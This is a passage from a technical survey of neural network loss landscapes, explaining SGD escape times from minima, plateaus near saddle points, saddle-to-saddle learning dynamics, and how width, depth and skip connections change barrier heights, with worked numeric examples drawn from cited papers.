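With a small learning rate, a run can't jump a barrier in one step, but noise can push it up the slope over many steps. The usual model of this replaces SGD with a continuous random process:

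dθ = −∇L dt + √s dB

Here θ is the weights and dB is a tiny random push, equally strong in every direction. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, and s sets the strength of the noise. If each entry of the mini-batch gradient has variance σ², then s = ησ², which equals the learning rate when the variance is 1. A larger mini-batch reduces σ² and therefore s.

If this process runs for long enough, the probability density of finding it at a given weight setting is proportional to exp(−2L/s). A saddle at a height H above a minimum is therefore less likely than the minimum by a factor of exp(−2H/s). The run has to visit the neighbourhood of the saddle in order to leave, so the escape time grows like

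exp(2H/s)

Chemists know this as the Arrhenius law, where H is the energy needed for a reaction and the temperature takes the place of s/2.

Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, proved a version of the law for surfaces with many minima. The process approaches its long-run distribution at a rate proportional to exp(−2H/s). They pair minima with saddles by the same rule as the loss barcode, and H is the length of the longest finite bar, which is √2 times the TO-score. The other bars determine the rates at which the process leaves the other minima.

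The effect of H depends strongly on s:

| Noise strength s | Factor for H = 0.1 | Factor for H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.1 | 7 | 55 |

Doubling the barrier multiplies the escape time by about 22,000 at the lower noise level but only by about 7 at the higher one, so a barrier that stops one training recipe may barely delay another.

Shi and colleagues illustrated this with a function of two weights that has four minima. Each run started near the worst minimum and had to cross two barriers, one for each weight, to reach the best one. Each barrier is about 0.109 high. For one weight, the average time to reach the top of a barrier is approximately

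π / √(curvature at the minimum × downward curvature at the top) × exp(2H/s)

This gives about 13 units of time at s = 0.1 and about 114 at s = 0.05. Each step covers s units of time, so these are roughly 130 and 2,300 steps. In 10,000 simulated runs at each learning rate, those at s = 0.1 reached the global minimum much faster.

With a large learning rate, noise keeps the run from settling at the bottom. Shi and colleagues proved that the average final loss exceeds the global minimum by an amount that grows with the learning rate s. They use this to explain why practitioners begin with a large learning rate, which carries the run across barriers, and reduce it later so that the run can settle. With H = 0.05, reducing s from 0.1 to 0.001 slows the approach to the long-run distribution by a factor of about 10⁴³.

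The theorem requires small s, uniform noise and a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues at any critical point. Neural networks often violate the last condition, and even the two-weight network does so along its branches of minima. The theorem also describes a continuous process, and the proven link to SGD holds only over a fixed length of time, with an error that depends on that length.

*Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) analyzes the steps of SGD directly. With a fixed learning rate η and Gaussian noise, the expected time to leave a poor minimum is at least exponential in 1/η. The paper also gives an example in which training gets harder although no barrier gets higher. The loss is a sum of d copies of the same one-weight function, and every weight starts in the poor minimum. The weights can cross the barrier one at a time, so its height is the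 same for every d. But the noise in all the weights adds up, so the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/d for the run to finish close to the global minimum. The expected time then grows exponentially with d.

The starting point also matters, because the longest finite bar may belong to a minimum that a run never visits. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) derives matching upper and lower bounds on the time SGD needs to reach the global minimum from a given start. Both bounds depend mainly on the hardest set of obstacles that the run may have to overcome on the way, and how hard they are to overcome depends on the noise as well as the shape of the surface.

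### Noise that shrinks with the loss

The Arrhenius law assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, but the strength of SGD's noise depends on the training errors. With a squared loss, each example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. When the errors are small, these gradients are small too, so mini-batch gradients differ little from one another.

In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) worked out how this affects escape times. They assumed that the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient, and found that near a minimum the noise variance along a direction with curvature h is about 2Lh/B, where B is the mini-batch size. The noise strength is then s = 2ηLh/B, which is proportional to the loss L.

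A short calculation shows how this changes the law. A small climb dL adds 2dL/s to the exponent of the escape time, and inserting the new s turns this into

(B/ηh) × dL/L

Adding up these contributions from the loss at the minimum, L*, to the loss at the saddle, Lˢ, gives (B/ηh) × log(Lˢ/L*). The escape time therefore grows like a power of the ratio between the two losses:

(Lˢ/L*)^(B/ηh)

In the full result of Mori and colleagues, the exponent is B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2, where n is the number of directions at the minimum with non-negligible curvature. For a small digit classifier, they estimated h at 95.6 and n at 9. With a mini-batch size B of 10 and a learning rate η of 0.01, the exponent would be about 7.

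Compare two minima under this exponent:

| Loss at minimum | Loss at saddle | Bar length | Ratio | Escape factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 128 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 6 | 280,000 |

Escaping the minimum with the shorter bar takes about 2,000 times as long. Among minima with bars of the same length, poor ones are the easiest to escape because their higher loss makes the noise stronger. At exactly zero loss, there is no noise, so a run can't escape, but it also doesn't need to. A loss barcode records the losses at both ends of each bar, so their ratio can be calculated from it. The TO-score keeps only the difference between them.

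Sharpness also matters, although it has no fixed relation to saddle height. A larger curvature h lowers the exponent, so SGD leaves sharp minima sooner than flat ones when the losses at the minimum and the saddle are the same. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, also let the noise grow with the loss, and found that the escape time depends polynomially on the barrier height instead of exponentially.

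Mori and colleagues tested parts of their theory in experiments. In a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on. They then measured escape in the digit classifier, which had one hidden layer of 10 neurons and sorted digits into odd and even. They trained it until its loss levelled off near 0.035, continued training with new settings, and recorded how long the loss took to rise to various multiples of its value when the settings changed. The times followed a power law whose exponent matched the theory.

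This experiment measured how long the noise takes to lift the loss to a chosen level, and the run did not have to find or cross a saddle. The researchers estimated that n was around 10, then chose n = 9 because it fitted the data. The experiment is good evidence that the climbing time depends on the loss ratio, but weaker evidence for the formula at a real saddle, because the derivation assumes that the main directions of curvature stay the same from the minimum to the saddle.

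The noise may also not be Gaussian. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) notes that heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces a very large step, can change how a run escapes, but that SGD can still stay in a poor minimum for an extremely long time if the barrier is large relative to the noise.

### Level paths that training avoids

The drift of SGD towards the flatter parts of a low-loss path can also stop a run from crossing a low saddle. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* explains the drift with a loss of two variables:

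L = ½g(y)x²

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the run can move along y without climbing. The function g(y) is the steepness of the valley's walls. Noise keeps pushing the run a little way up the walls, and from there the downhill direction points partly towards places where the walls are gentler. In the long run, the probability density at a position y is proportional to 1/√g(y). (The paper's formula omits a factor of ½, which would give 1/g(y).)

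With one wall direction, making the walls four times as steep only halves the density. But if 100 directions become four times as steep halfway along the path, the density there falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At s = 0.02, a barrier of height 0.69 would reduce the density by the same factor. Extra noise makes the run drift faster but doesn't change these density ratios, so it doesn't help the run through the narrow section the way it helps it over a barrier.

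In the study's image classifiers, all the measured curvatures rose towards the middle of the path, so the two ends were flatter. Near one end, SGD kept drifting outwards even though the loss rose in that direction. Adam and SGD with momentum responded to the curvature more strongly than plain SGD. The experiment returned the networks to the path after every 15 steps, so a run free to leave the path might find a better route.

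### Errors in the measured height

The height from a path search is an upper bound on the true height. Under the Arrhenius law, even a moderate overestimate greatly lengthens the predicted escape time. Suppose the true bar has length 0.1 and the best path found gives 0.2. The predicted time is then too long by a factor of 22,000 at s = 0.02 and a factor of 7 at s = 0.1.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. If a search works less well on one of two architectures, that architecture will seem to have longer bars even if the true bars are equal. Two networks whose measured heights differ by 0.1 may therefore have the same escape time.

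### A global minimum that training misses

Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, built a case in which training fails every time. Their network has one input, one output and five hidden layers of five ReLU neurons, which gives it 136 weights. They set the weights by hand so that the output was a rapid zigzag added to a slowly varying curve, and trained new networks of the same shape to reproduce this output. The hand-set weights fit it perfectly, so the global minimum has zero loss and a known position.

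They trained 320,000 networks for 50,000 steps each, half with gradient descent and momentum and half with Adadelta, a method that adapts the step size of each weight as Adam does. None of them reached the global minimum. The typical network learned the slow curve without the zigzag and had a mean squared error of about 0.0045. The loss usually stopped changing visibly after a few hundred steps. At the end points they examined, the Hessian had only positive eigenvalues, most of them very small. To calculate the Hessian, they replaced ReLU with a nearly identical smooth function.

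These runs clearly settled near poor minima, but high saddles may not be why they stayed there. Gamst and Walker used the nudged elastic band to find paths between the global minimum and 100 of the local minima. Along each path from the local minimum, the loss stays nearly level, with small bumps, and then drops suddenly close to the global minimum. On the level part, the weights change but the network's output hardly does, and the zigzag appears only at the end.

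On a path like this, the slope does not indicate where the global minimum is. The researchers also trained on the full dataset at every step, so there was no mini-batch noise to carry a run over even a small bump. But noise would probably not have been enough. The local minima lie at a distance of about 10 from the global minimum in a 136-dimensional space. A shell between the distances 9.5 and 10.5 has about 10¹³⁹ times the volume of a ball of radius 1 around the global minimum. A run that wanders through the level region therefore has almost no chance of finding the drop by accident.

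Gamst and Walker say the barriers are too high for either training method to climb. Their plots don't show whether this is true, because they give the loss only at the pivots. The loss between pivots was much higher, since the valleys curve so sharply that a straight segment cuts through their walls. The plotted heights are therefore too low for these straight-segment paths, but a path that followed the curves closely could be as level as the plots suggest.

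Training can succeed even when the loss along a path stays level and then drops. According to *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022), Frankle repeated the straight-line test in 2020 with modern image classifiers. The loss never rose between the initial and the trained weights, but it stayed high until close to the end, even though the networks trained well. The loss along a single path shows how far the surface drops, but not how wide a region training can find that drop from.

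The target function was also unusual. Gamst and Walker note that a network should learn the output of another trained network fairly easily, because trained networks tend to produce smooth functions, but a network with hand-set weights can produce functions that training never would. They also trained a network with ten layers of ten neurons on the same data. The smaller network's weight space fits inside the larger one's, and the extra directions tend to turn the smaller network's local minima into saddles, so the larger network can learn more complex functions.

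## Plateaus at saddles met during descent

A run that meets a saddle on its way down has no barrier to cross, unlike a run escaping a poor minimum, which has to climb. Here the saddle's height is the loss at which the training curve goes flat, and a higher saddle doesn't necessarily produce a longer plateau.

### How long the first plateau lasts

A network that starts with small weights starts next to a saddle, the point where it outputs zero. Rawal and DeWeese worked out how long such a network takes to get away. Their law already holds for a chain of single weights, f(x) = w_L⋯w₂·w₁·x, with inputs of variance 1 and the squared loss with a factor of ½. Let Γ be the correlation between input and target, the average of x·y. Suppose that the first r weights all start at a small value ε, and that the remaining weights have an ordinary size and a fixed product κ. Each small weight w then follows

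dw/dt = κ(Γ − κwʳ)·wʳ⁻¹

While w is small, the term κwʳ hardly matters, which leaves

dw/dt = κΓ·wʳ⁻¹

If r is 1, the weight grows at a constant speed. If r is 2, it grows exponentially. If r is 3 or more, a small weight grows much more slowly than that, because its speed contains w squared or a higher power. The time it takes to grow from ε to a threshold ϑ is

- (ϑ − ε) / κΓ for r = 1
- log(ϑ/ε) / κΓ for r = 2
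- (ε^−(r−2) − ϑ^−(r−2)) / ((r − 2)κΓ) for r ≥ 3

With κΓ = 1 and ϑ = 0.1, the times are:

| Small weights r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | about 500,000 |

The loss during the wait is the same in every row, because a network that outputs zero has a loss of half the average squared target, whatever r is. With one small weight, the loss has a slope at this point, so there is no saddle and no plateau. With two, the point is a strict saddle, and with three or more it is a non-strict saddle. Saddles of the same height can therefore delay a run by anywhere from 2.3 to 500,000 units of time.

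Most of the wait comes at the beginning. In the longest case, the weights take 375,000 units of time to double from 0.001 to 0.002, while the loss hardly changes. A run on such a plateau therefore looks finished until shortly before the plateau ends.

### The law for nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese proved the same law for fully connected networks of any fixed width with one output. The activation function must be smooth, pass through zero and have a positive slope there, as tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) do. The first r weight matrices start at scale ε and the others at scale 1, and training follows the gradient flow. Γ is now the length of a vector, the average of y·x over the data. The escape time is the time until the typical gain of the small layers reaches a fixed threshold, and as ε shrinks it is of order

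- 1/Γ for r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- ε^−(r−2)/Γ for r ≥ 3

"Of order" means the time lies between two constant multiples of the expression. The constants can depend on the total depth, the width, the activation function and the data, but the power of ε depends only on r. The wait is logarithmic for a 50-layer network with two small layers, and of order 1/ε² for a four-layer network in which every layer is small.

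The proof also assumes that the correlation between the network's initial output and the target is at least a positive constant times εʳ. A random initialization can fail this condition.

The full network reduces to the chain for two reasons. First, the activation function is almost a straight line near zero, so the network acts like a linear one, and the data push it in a single direction, the average of y·x. Second, the small layers grow together, because in a linear network the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant, as w₁² − w₂² does in the two-weight network. With another activation function σ, the difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a neuron. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the drift is negligible until the run has left the saddle.

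Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on conditions they had not used to fit it. For each r from 1 to 6, they measured the escape time at one value of ε to set the unknown constant, then predicted the times at the other values. The predictions agreed closely with simulations from 12 random starts. For three activation functions at r = 4, the measured constant changed by less than 4% as ε rose from 12% to 40% of the threshold.

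They also tested the role of Γ. A target can contain several features, and because Γ is the length of a vector sum, features that push in opposite directions partly cancel. When the researchers rotated two equally strong features towards cancellation, the escape time rose in proportion to 1/Γ. Over 18 conditions, predictions of held-out escape times from Γ had an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% when the features' strengths were added without regard to direction.

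A single measurement on MNIST fixed the law's constant. The law then predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting scales and images from CIFAR-10. It also held for ordinary gradient descent and mini-batch SGD, although the proof covers only gradient flow.

The theorem covers only the first escape. It excludes ReLU because the proof needs a smooth function at zero, where ReLU has a kink. It also doesn't apply to networks whose layers all start at ordinary scale, because they don't start near this saddle.

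### The same height with different plateaus

Rescaling the targets can make a saddle higher and its plateau shorter. Doubling every target quadruples the loss at the saddle where the network outputs zero. It also doubles Γ, so the weights reach the threshold in half the time.

Duration can also change while the height stays fixed. Take independent Gaussian inputs and the target

y = a·x₁ + b·(x₂² − 1)/√2, with a² + b² = 1

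The average of y² is always 1, so the saddle's height is ½. The second term has no linear correlation with any input, so Γ = a. Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 makes the wait at the saddle about ten times as long if the other constants stay the same. At a = 0, the theorem no longer applies, and any escape must come from higher-order effects on a different timescale.

This example also shows that the visible plateau can continue after the run leaves the saddle. Rawal and DeWeese calculated what share of the loss the network can remove by growing only in the direction that the first escape uses. Here that share is a², which is 1% for a = 0.1, so the loss curve still looks flat after the escape.

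Predictive coding, a training method that came out of theories of the brain, provides a third comparison. It adjusts the activities of the neurons before it updates the weights, which in effect replaces the loss with a different function, called the energy. Innocenti and colleagues derived a formula for this energy in linear networks. For the three-weight network it gives

E = ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)² / (1 + w₃² + w₂²w₃²)

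At the origin the energy is ½, the same as the loss. But when w₁ = w₂ = 0, the energy is ½/(1 + w₃²), which curves downward as w₃ moves away from zero. The saddle is therefore strict, and w₃ grows from 0.01 to 0.1 in about 2.3 units of time, compared with 90 for the ordinary loss. Innocenti and colleagues proved that the origin is strict for linear networks of any depth under this energy. In their experiments, SGD at the same learning rate left the region near zero much faster on the energy than on the loss, including in non-linear and convolutional networks.

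The height does matter if the computing budget runs out on the plateau, because it is then the loss of the finished model.

### From saddle to saddle

After escaping its first saddle, a training run may approach another with a lower loss. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied this pattern by scaling random starting weights by a factor α and taking α to zero. The time to leave the origin grows like log(1/α) for two weight matrices and like α^−(L−2) for L > 2 matrices, which matches the law above when every layer starts small.

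They proved that the run leaves along a path on which every weight matrix has rank one, so the wide network behaves like a chain with one neuron per layer. The run then comes close to a second saddle, where that narrow network has finished learning. This result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three weight matrices. For deeper networks they could guarantee a probability of only ½, because they couldn't rule out that some runs get stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it.

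They conjectured that the run continues to a saddle of rank two, then rank three, until the network fits the data. Two obstacles stand in the way of a proof:

- The run reaches the second saddle from a particular direction, not a random one, and this may be one of the rare directions from which it can't escape.
- In deep networks, the loss curves upward in some directions at the second saddle, so the analysis of the origin doesn't carry over.

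In one experiment, a network with four weight matrices and 100 neurons per hidden layer was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank three. Its loss curve had three plateaus.

For two weight matrices, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the whole sequence. The network has to reproduce a target matrix, and it learns the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent components, from the largest to the smallest. A component with singular value σ grows from a size of order ρ and appears after a time proportional to log(1/ρ)/σ. The loss on each plateau comes from the components that the network has yet to learn. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1 and the loss is the sum of the squares of the missing ones, the run goes through these stages:

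| Learned so far | Loss on the plateau | Plateau ends at | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Times are in units proportional to log(1/ρ). The lowest saddle has the longest plateau. If the smallest singular value were 0.1 instead of 1, the last saddle would have a loss of only 0.01, and the run would stay there 19 times as long.

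Training with long plateaus can lead to a better solution than training without them. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Networks that started from very small weights had a test error close to zero. Networks that started from large weights trained quickly, without plateaus, but did no better on the missing entries than predicting zero would.

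### Why nonlinear networks also learn in stages

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the picture to ReLU, convolutional and attention models. The units in this account are neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels in a convolutional layer and heads in an attention layer. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal under gradient flow and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. A run that comes close to such weight settings stays near them as the loss falls, until it approaches the best solution the narrower network can reach, which is usually a saddle of the full network. The weights of one more unit then become distinct, and the process repeats. In this way, ReLU networks gain kinks, convolutional networks gain kernels and attention models gain heads.

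What singles out the next unit depends on the architecture. In linear networks all units grow together, and the direction with the largest singular value grows fastest. In a simplified attention model without the softmax function, each unit's contribution is quadratic in its key and query weights, and the growth resembles

dv/dt = v²

Under this equation, the unit that starts ahead increases its lead. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second is still at about 0.04 when the first reaches 1.

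The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the network and the data, as simulations confirmed. Adding units shortened the plateaus of the attention model, because the largest values in a bigger random sample lie closer together, but hardly changed those of linear networks. Making the singular values equal removed every plateau of a linear network except the first, but the attention model kept its later plateaus. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

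A run can reach saddles later in training even if it doesn't start near one. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights. The loss fell immediately and then went through plateaus, because each run began close to the weight settings of a narrower network.

Some networks don't fit the pattern. With small weights, a tanh network first develops weight matrices of rank one, as a linear network does. But tanh neurons with proportional weights don't act like a single neuron once the weights grow, so nothing guides training to the next saddle. The analysis of training over time covers only networks with two layers, although many deeper networks showed the same stages in simulations. Zhang and colleagues also don't know whether their list of critical points is complete. If it were, the network at every plateau would be computing something a narrower network could compute.

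*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* extends the theory of the first escape to deeper networks with ReLU-like activations. Near the origin, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the change in loss by c^L, where L is the number of layers. The analysis uses this scaling in place of the derivatives that ReLU lacks. With more than two layers, the escape time again grows at least like α^−(L−2), where α is the scale of the starting weights, so networks with smaller starting weights take longer to escape. Along the fastest escape path, the weight matrices of the later layers have nearly rank one, but those of the first few layers can have a higher rank. In one small dataset, the first weight matrix has rank two.

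Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied later saddles, at which some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They proved that a run that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time. Meanwhile, the weights of the idle neurons stay small but settle into a fixed direction. In experiments, the run then moved to another saddle of the same type with more neurons in use. They based a training method on this pattern, which starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. No one has proved that deep nonlinear networks follow the saddle-to-saddle pattern from start to finish.

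In attention models, the attention weights can learn later than the other weights. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model that starts from weights of size ε. In the first stage, which lasts a time of order log(1/ε), the outer weight matrices grow into a rank-one pattern. The matrices that control attention stay at size ε during this stage because their gradient vanishes at the origin. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes an attention model that learns the eigenvectors of its data one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. If the model stays too long near one saddle, training may end before it has learned the more complex features.

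The wait also depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once. Abbe and colleagues, in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, call this number the leap. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3, because it has no simpler terms from which the network could learn which inputs matter. They conjectured that learning time grows like d^max(leap, 2), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs, and proved a version of this for some two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, the formula gives 10,000 for the first target and 1,000,000 for the second. If both targets have the same average square, the saddle at zero output is equally high for both.

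### Guarantees for random starts

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. Near such a saddle, each step increases the run's distance from it along the downward directions. Only points with no component in those directions can converge, and they form a thin set with no volume. With a small enough learning rate, a gradient step can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none, so the starting points that reach the thin set after any number of steps have no volume either.

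Passing close to one strict saddle usually delays training only briefly. A run at distance δ from the thin set escapes in a time of about log(1/δ)/c, where c is the size of the downward curvature. Even for δ = 0.000001, this is only about 14/c.

A series of strict saddles can delay descent much longer than a single one. In 2017 Du and colleagues constructed functions on which gradient descent, from an ordinary random start, takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of weights. In a simplified version, one weight at each saddle has to grow to 1 before the run can leave, and it grows exponentially at rate 1. Meanwhile, all the weights needed at later saddles shrink at the same rate. If every weight starts at 1/e, the first wait lasts 1 unit of time. The second weight has by then shrunk to 1/e², so the second wait lasts 2 units, the third 4 and the fourth 8. The 30th lasts about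 540 million. These waits don't depend on the heights of the saddles.

In linear networks, by contrast, the components not yet learned keep growing during each plateau, which shortens the later ones.

Noise removes the exponential delay. If a random nudge resets the next weight to at least 0.001 at each saddle, no wait lasts longer than 6.9 units, and 30 saddles take at most 207. This speedup requires negative curvature and noise with a component in the downward direction. A nudge helps less at a non-strict saddle. With r = 4, weights nudged to 0.001 still need 500,000 units to grow to 0.1. SGD may also have no noise at the origin, as in the three-weight network.

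### A loss level at which descent stalls

On some random surfaces, the height of a critical point helps predict whether descent succeeds. In 2019 Sarao Mannelli and colleagues analysed gradient flow on a problem from statistical physics, recovering a hidden vector from noisy measurements. One set of measurements contains the product of every pair of the vector's entries, with noise variance Δ₂, and another contains the product of every triple, with noise variance Δ₃ (both in the model's standard units). The loss weights each set by the inverse of its noise variance.

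The noise makes this loss a random surface like those Bray and Dean studied. The Hessian's eigenvalues on such a surface form a semicircle that shifts with height. At one height, called the threshold level, the left edge of the semicircle touches zero, so typical critical points are saddles above this level and minima below it. Gradient flow from a random start descends to the threshold level and slows down there because it runs out of downward directions.

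The hidden vector can provide one more. It adds a single direction of strength 1/Δ₂ to the Hessian. By a standard result on random matrices, this produces a separate negative eigenvalue at the threshold level only if the strength exceeds half the radius of the semicircle:

1/Δ₂ > √(1/Δ₂ + 2/Δ₃)

If the condition holds, the states at the threshold level are unstable towards the hidden vector, and the flow finds a good minimum even though the surface can have exponentially many poor ones. Otherwise the flow stalls. For Δ₂ = 0.5, the left side of the condition is 2. With Δ₃ = 2 the right side is 1.73 and the flow succeeds, but with Δ₃ = 0.5 it is 2.45 and the flow fails. Cleaner measurements of the triples thus make the problem harder for gradient flow, because the loss gives them more weight and the surface becomes rougher.

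The threshold level is informative on these surfaces because height and curvature are linked. In the networks above, height does not determine curvature, since saddles at zero output can be strict or completely flat at the same height.

In 2020 the same group found a similar transition in phase retrieval, a problem closer to neural networks. The task is to recover a vector from the sizes, but not the signs, of its projections onto random directions. This is equivalent to training a single neuron with a squared activation. With few measurements per input dimension, gradient flow gets trapped in poor minima. Above a critical ratio of measurements to dimensions, those minima develop a downward direction towards the solution, and in simulations the flow followed it.

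## How depth, width, skip connections and normalisation change saddle height

In phase retrieval, more measurements created downhill paths out of poor minima. Changing the network can also create new paths, and in the two-weight network the effect can be calculated exactly.

### One more hidden unit

A second hidden unit removes the barrier of ½ in the two-weight network, because one unit can stand in while the other changes sign. A single rotation does the same. Let a hold the two input weights and b the two output weights, so that each is a point in the plane. The loss becomes

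L = ½(a·b − 1)²

and every pair with a·b = 1 is a minimum. The old minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correspond to a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0), where the second unit is idle. Now turn both vectors together through half a circle:

a = b = (cos t, sin t), for t from 0 to π

At every t, a·b = cos² t + sin² t = 1, so the loss stays at zero.

With the extra unit, the saddle at the origin is still there, and its loss is still ½. But the loss there now curves downward in two independent directions, so the saddle has index 2 and no longer forms a barrier between the minima. A run from tiny weights still starts next to the saddle and spends about as long on the surrounding plateau as before.

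Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call a critical point spurious if it comes from the way the weights combine rather than from the set of functions the network can compute. The origin of the two-weight network is an example, because the network also outputs zero at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, where the gradient isn't zero. An architecture that combines its weights differently can therefore move such a saddle, or stop it from separating minima, and still compute the same functions.

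Trager and colleagues also counted the separate pieces of the set of weight settings that make a linear network compute a given target matrix. These settings are the global minima if the network can fit the target exactly. Let r be the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output layers. If the target has rank r, the set has 2ᵇ pieces, where b is the number of hidden layers with exactly r units. If the target has a lower rank, there is one piece.

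| Layer widths, input to output | Rank of target | b | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |

In these networks, extra depth adds pieces and spare width removes them. Width without spare capacity leaves the number of pieces unchanged, as the last row shows. Zhao and colleagues explain why for square weight matrices, where the first matrix has either a positive or a negative determinant and any path from one sign to the other must pass through a matrix whose determinant is zero.

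This also gives the height of the barrier. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the network's matrix and the target, and let σ be the target's smallest singular value. Every matrix with determinant zero is at least σ away from the target, so the loss on the path must reach at least ½σ². A path that shrinks the weakest component to zero, crosses over and grows the component back reaches exactly this height. In the two-weight network σ is 1, so the barrier height is ½.

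### One skip connection

A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. Add one around the first two layers of the three-weight network:

f(x) = w₃·(w₂w₁ + 1)·x

Zhao and colleagues showed that adding a skip connection to a network with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reduces the number of separate pieces formed by the minima from four to three. Without the skip connection, a minimum has w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂), so (w₁, w₂) can be anywhere in the plane except on the two axes, which divide it into four quarters. With the skip connection, w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂ + 1), so (w₁, w₂) can be anywhere except on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = −1, which divides the plane into three regions.

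The skip connection does not lower the barriers between the remaining pieces. Any path from one piece to another passes through a network that outputs zero, so the height is still ½. The skip connection does change the position and shape of the saddles. The origin is no longer a critical point, because the slope in the w₃ direction there is −1. A run from tiny weights therefore goes downhill at once, whereas without the skip connection it would stall near a non-strict saddle, so training is much faster in this example. The saddles now lie at w₃ = 0 and w₁w₂ = −1, and each is strict, with a downward curvature of √(w₁² + w₂²), which is at least √2.

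### A spare neuron in nonlinear networks

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden neurons can compute it if neuron A responds when at least one input is 1 and neuron B responds only when both are. Swapping A and B gives a second minimum. Draxler and colleagues point out that any path between the two minima passes through networks that get at least one of the four input combinations wrong.

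A third neuron, C, makes a level path possible. It starts with an output weight of zero, and the path has three steps:

1. Move C's input weights to B's values, then shift B's output weight to C.
2. B now has no effect, so move its input weights to A's values and shift A's output weight to B.
3. A now has no effect, so move its input weights to C's values and shift C's output weight to A.

A and B have exchanged roles. Output weight moves only between two neurons with equal input weights, so the network's output never changes. Draxler and colleagues note that a second layer of two neurons would also allow a zero-loss path.

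Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a general version for smooth activation functions. If a network reaches zero loss only at isolated points that differ just in the order of their neurons, adding one neuron to every hidden layer joins these points into a single connected zero-loss set. For example, a network with three hidden layers of four neurons would have 24³ = 13,824 such points, and they would all be connected with five neurons per layer.

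A network can be wide enough for its global minima to be connected and still not train reliably. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks from 50 random starts to reproduce the output of a network with four hidden neurons. With five hidden neurons, only some runs reached a global minimum, but with 45, they consistently did. The global minima are connected at both widths, so a barrier between them can't explain the difference. They also counted the flat subspaces that make up the global minima and those that make up the critical points inherited from smaller networks. The inherited critical points have far more subspaces when there are few extra neurons, and the global minima have more when there are many. This may explain why wider networks are easier to train, but the count doesn't measure how often descent encounters either kind of subspace.

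*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) generalises the copied-neuron construction and proves that the loss surface of a wide network contains every critical point of every narrower one, with the same loss. Şimşek and colleagues add that a saddle of the smaller network remains a saddle in the larger one. Widening a network therefore never removes a saddle height from the surface, though it can stop saddles at that height from separating regions of low loss.

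Mehta and colleagues trained XOR networks with tanh neurons and a penalty on the squared weights. They found that the best solution with two hidden neurons becomes a saddle of index N − 2 in a network with N > 2 hidden neurons. With N = 3, the saddle has index 1 and the third neuron's weights are all zero. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of all that neuron's weights leaves the output unchanged, so the two ways down lead to equivalent networks that differ only in those signs. With four or more hidden neurons, the index is at least 2 and the point no longer separates two downhill regions.

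The numbers of minima and index-1 saddles grew rapidly as Mehta and colleagues added neurons, but with three or more hidden neurons nearly all the minima fitted the four cases. A stronger penalty reduced the number of minima, although it generally raises the remaining barriers from lower to higher minima. The penalty also turned the setting with all weights at zero into a poor minimum, but in the network with one hidden neuron the barrier around that minimum was only about 10⁻¹¹.

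### Exhaustive measurements and a rate

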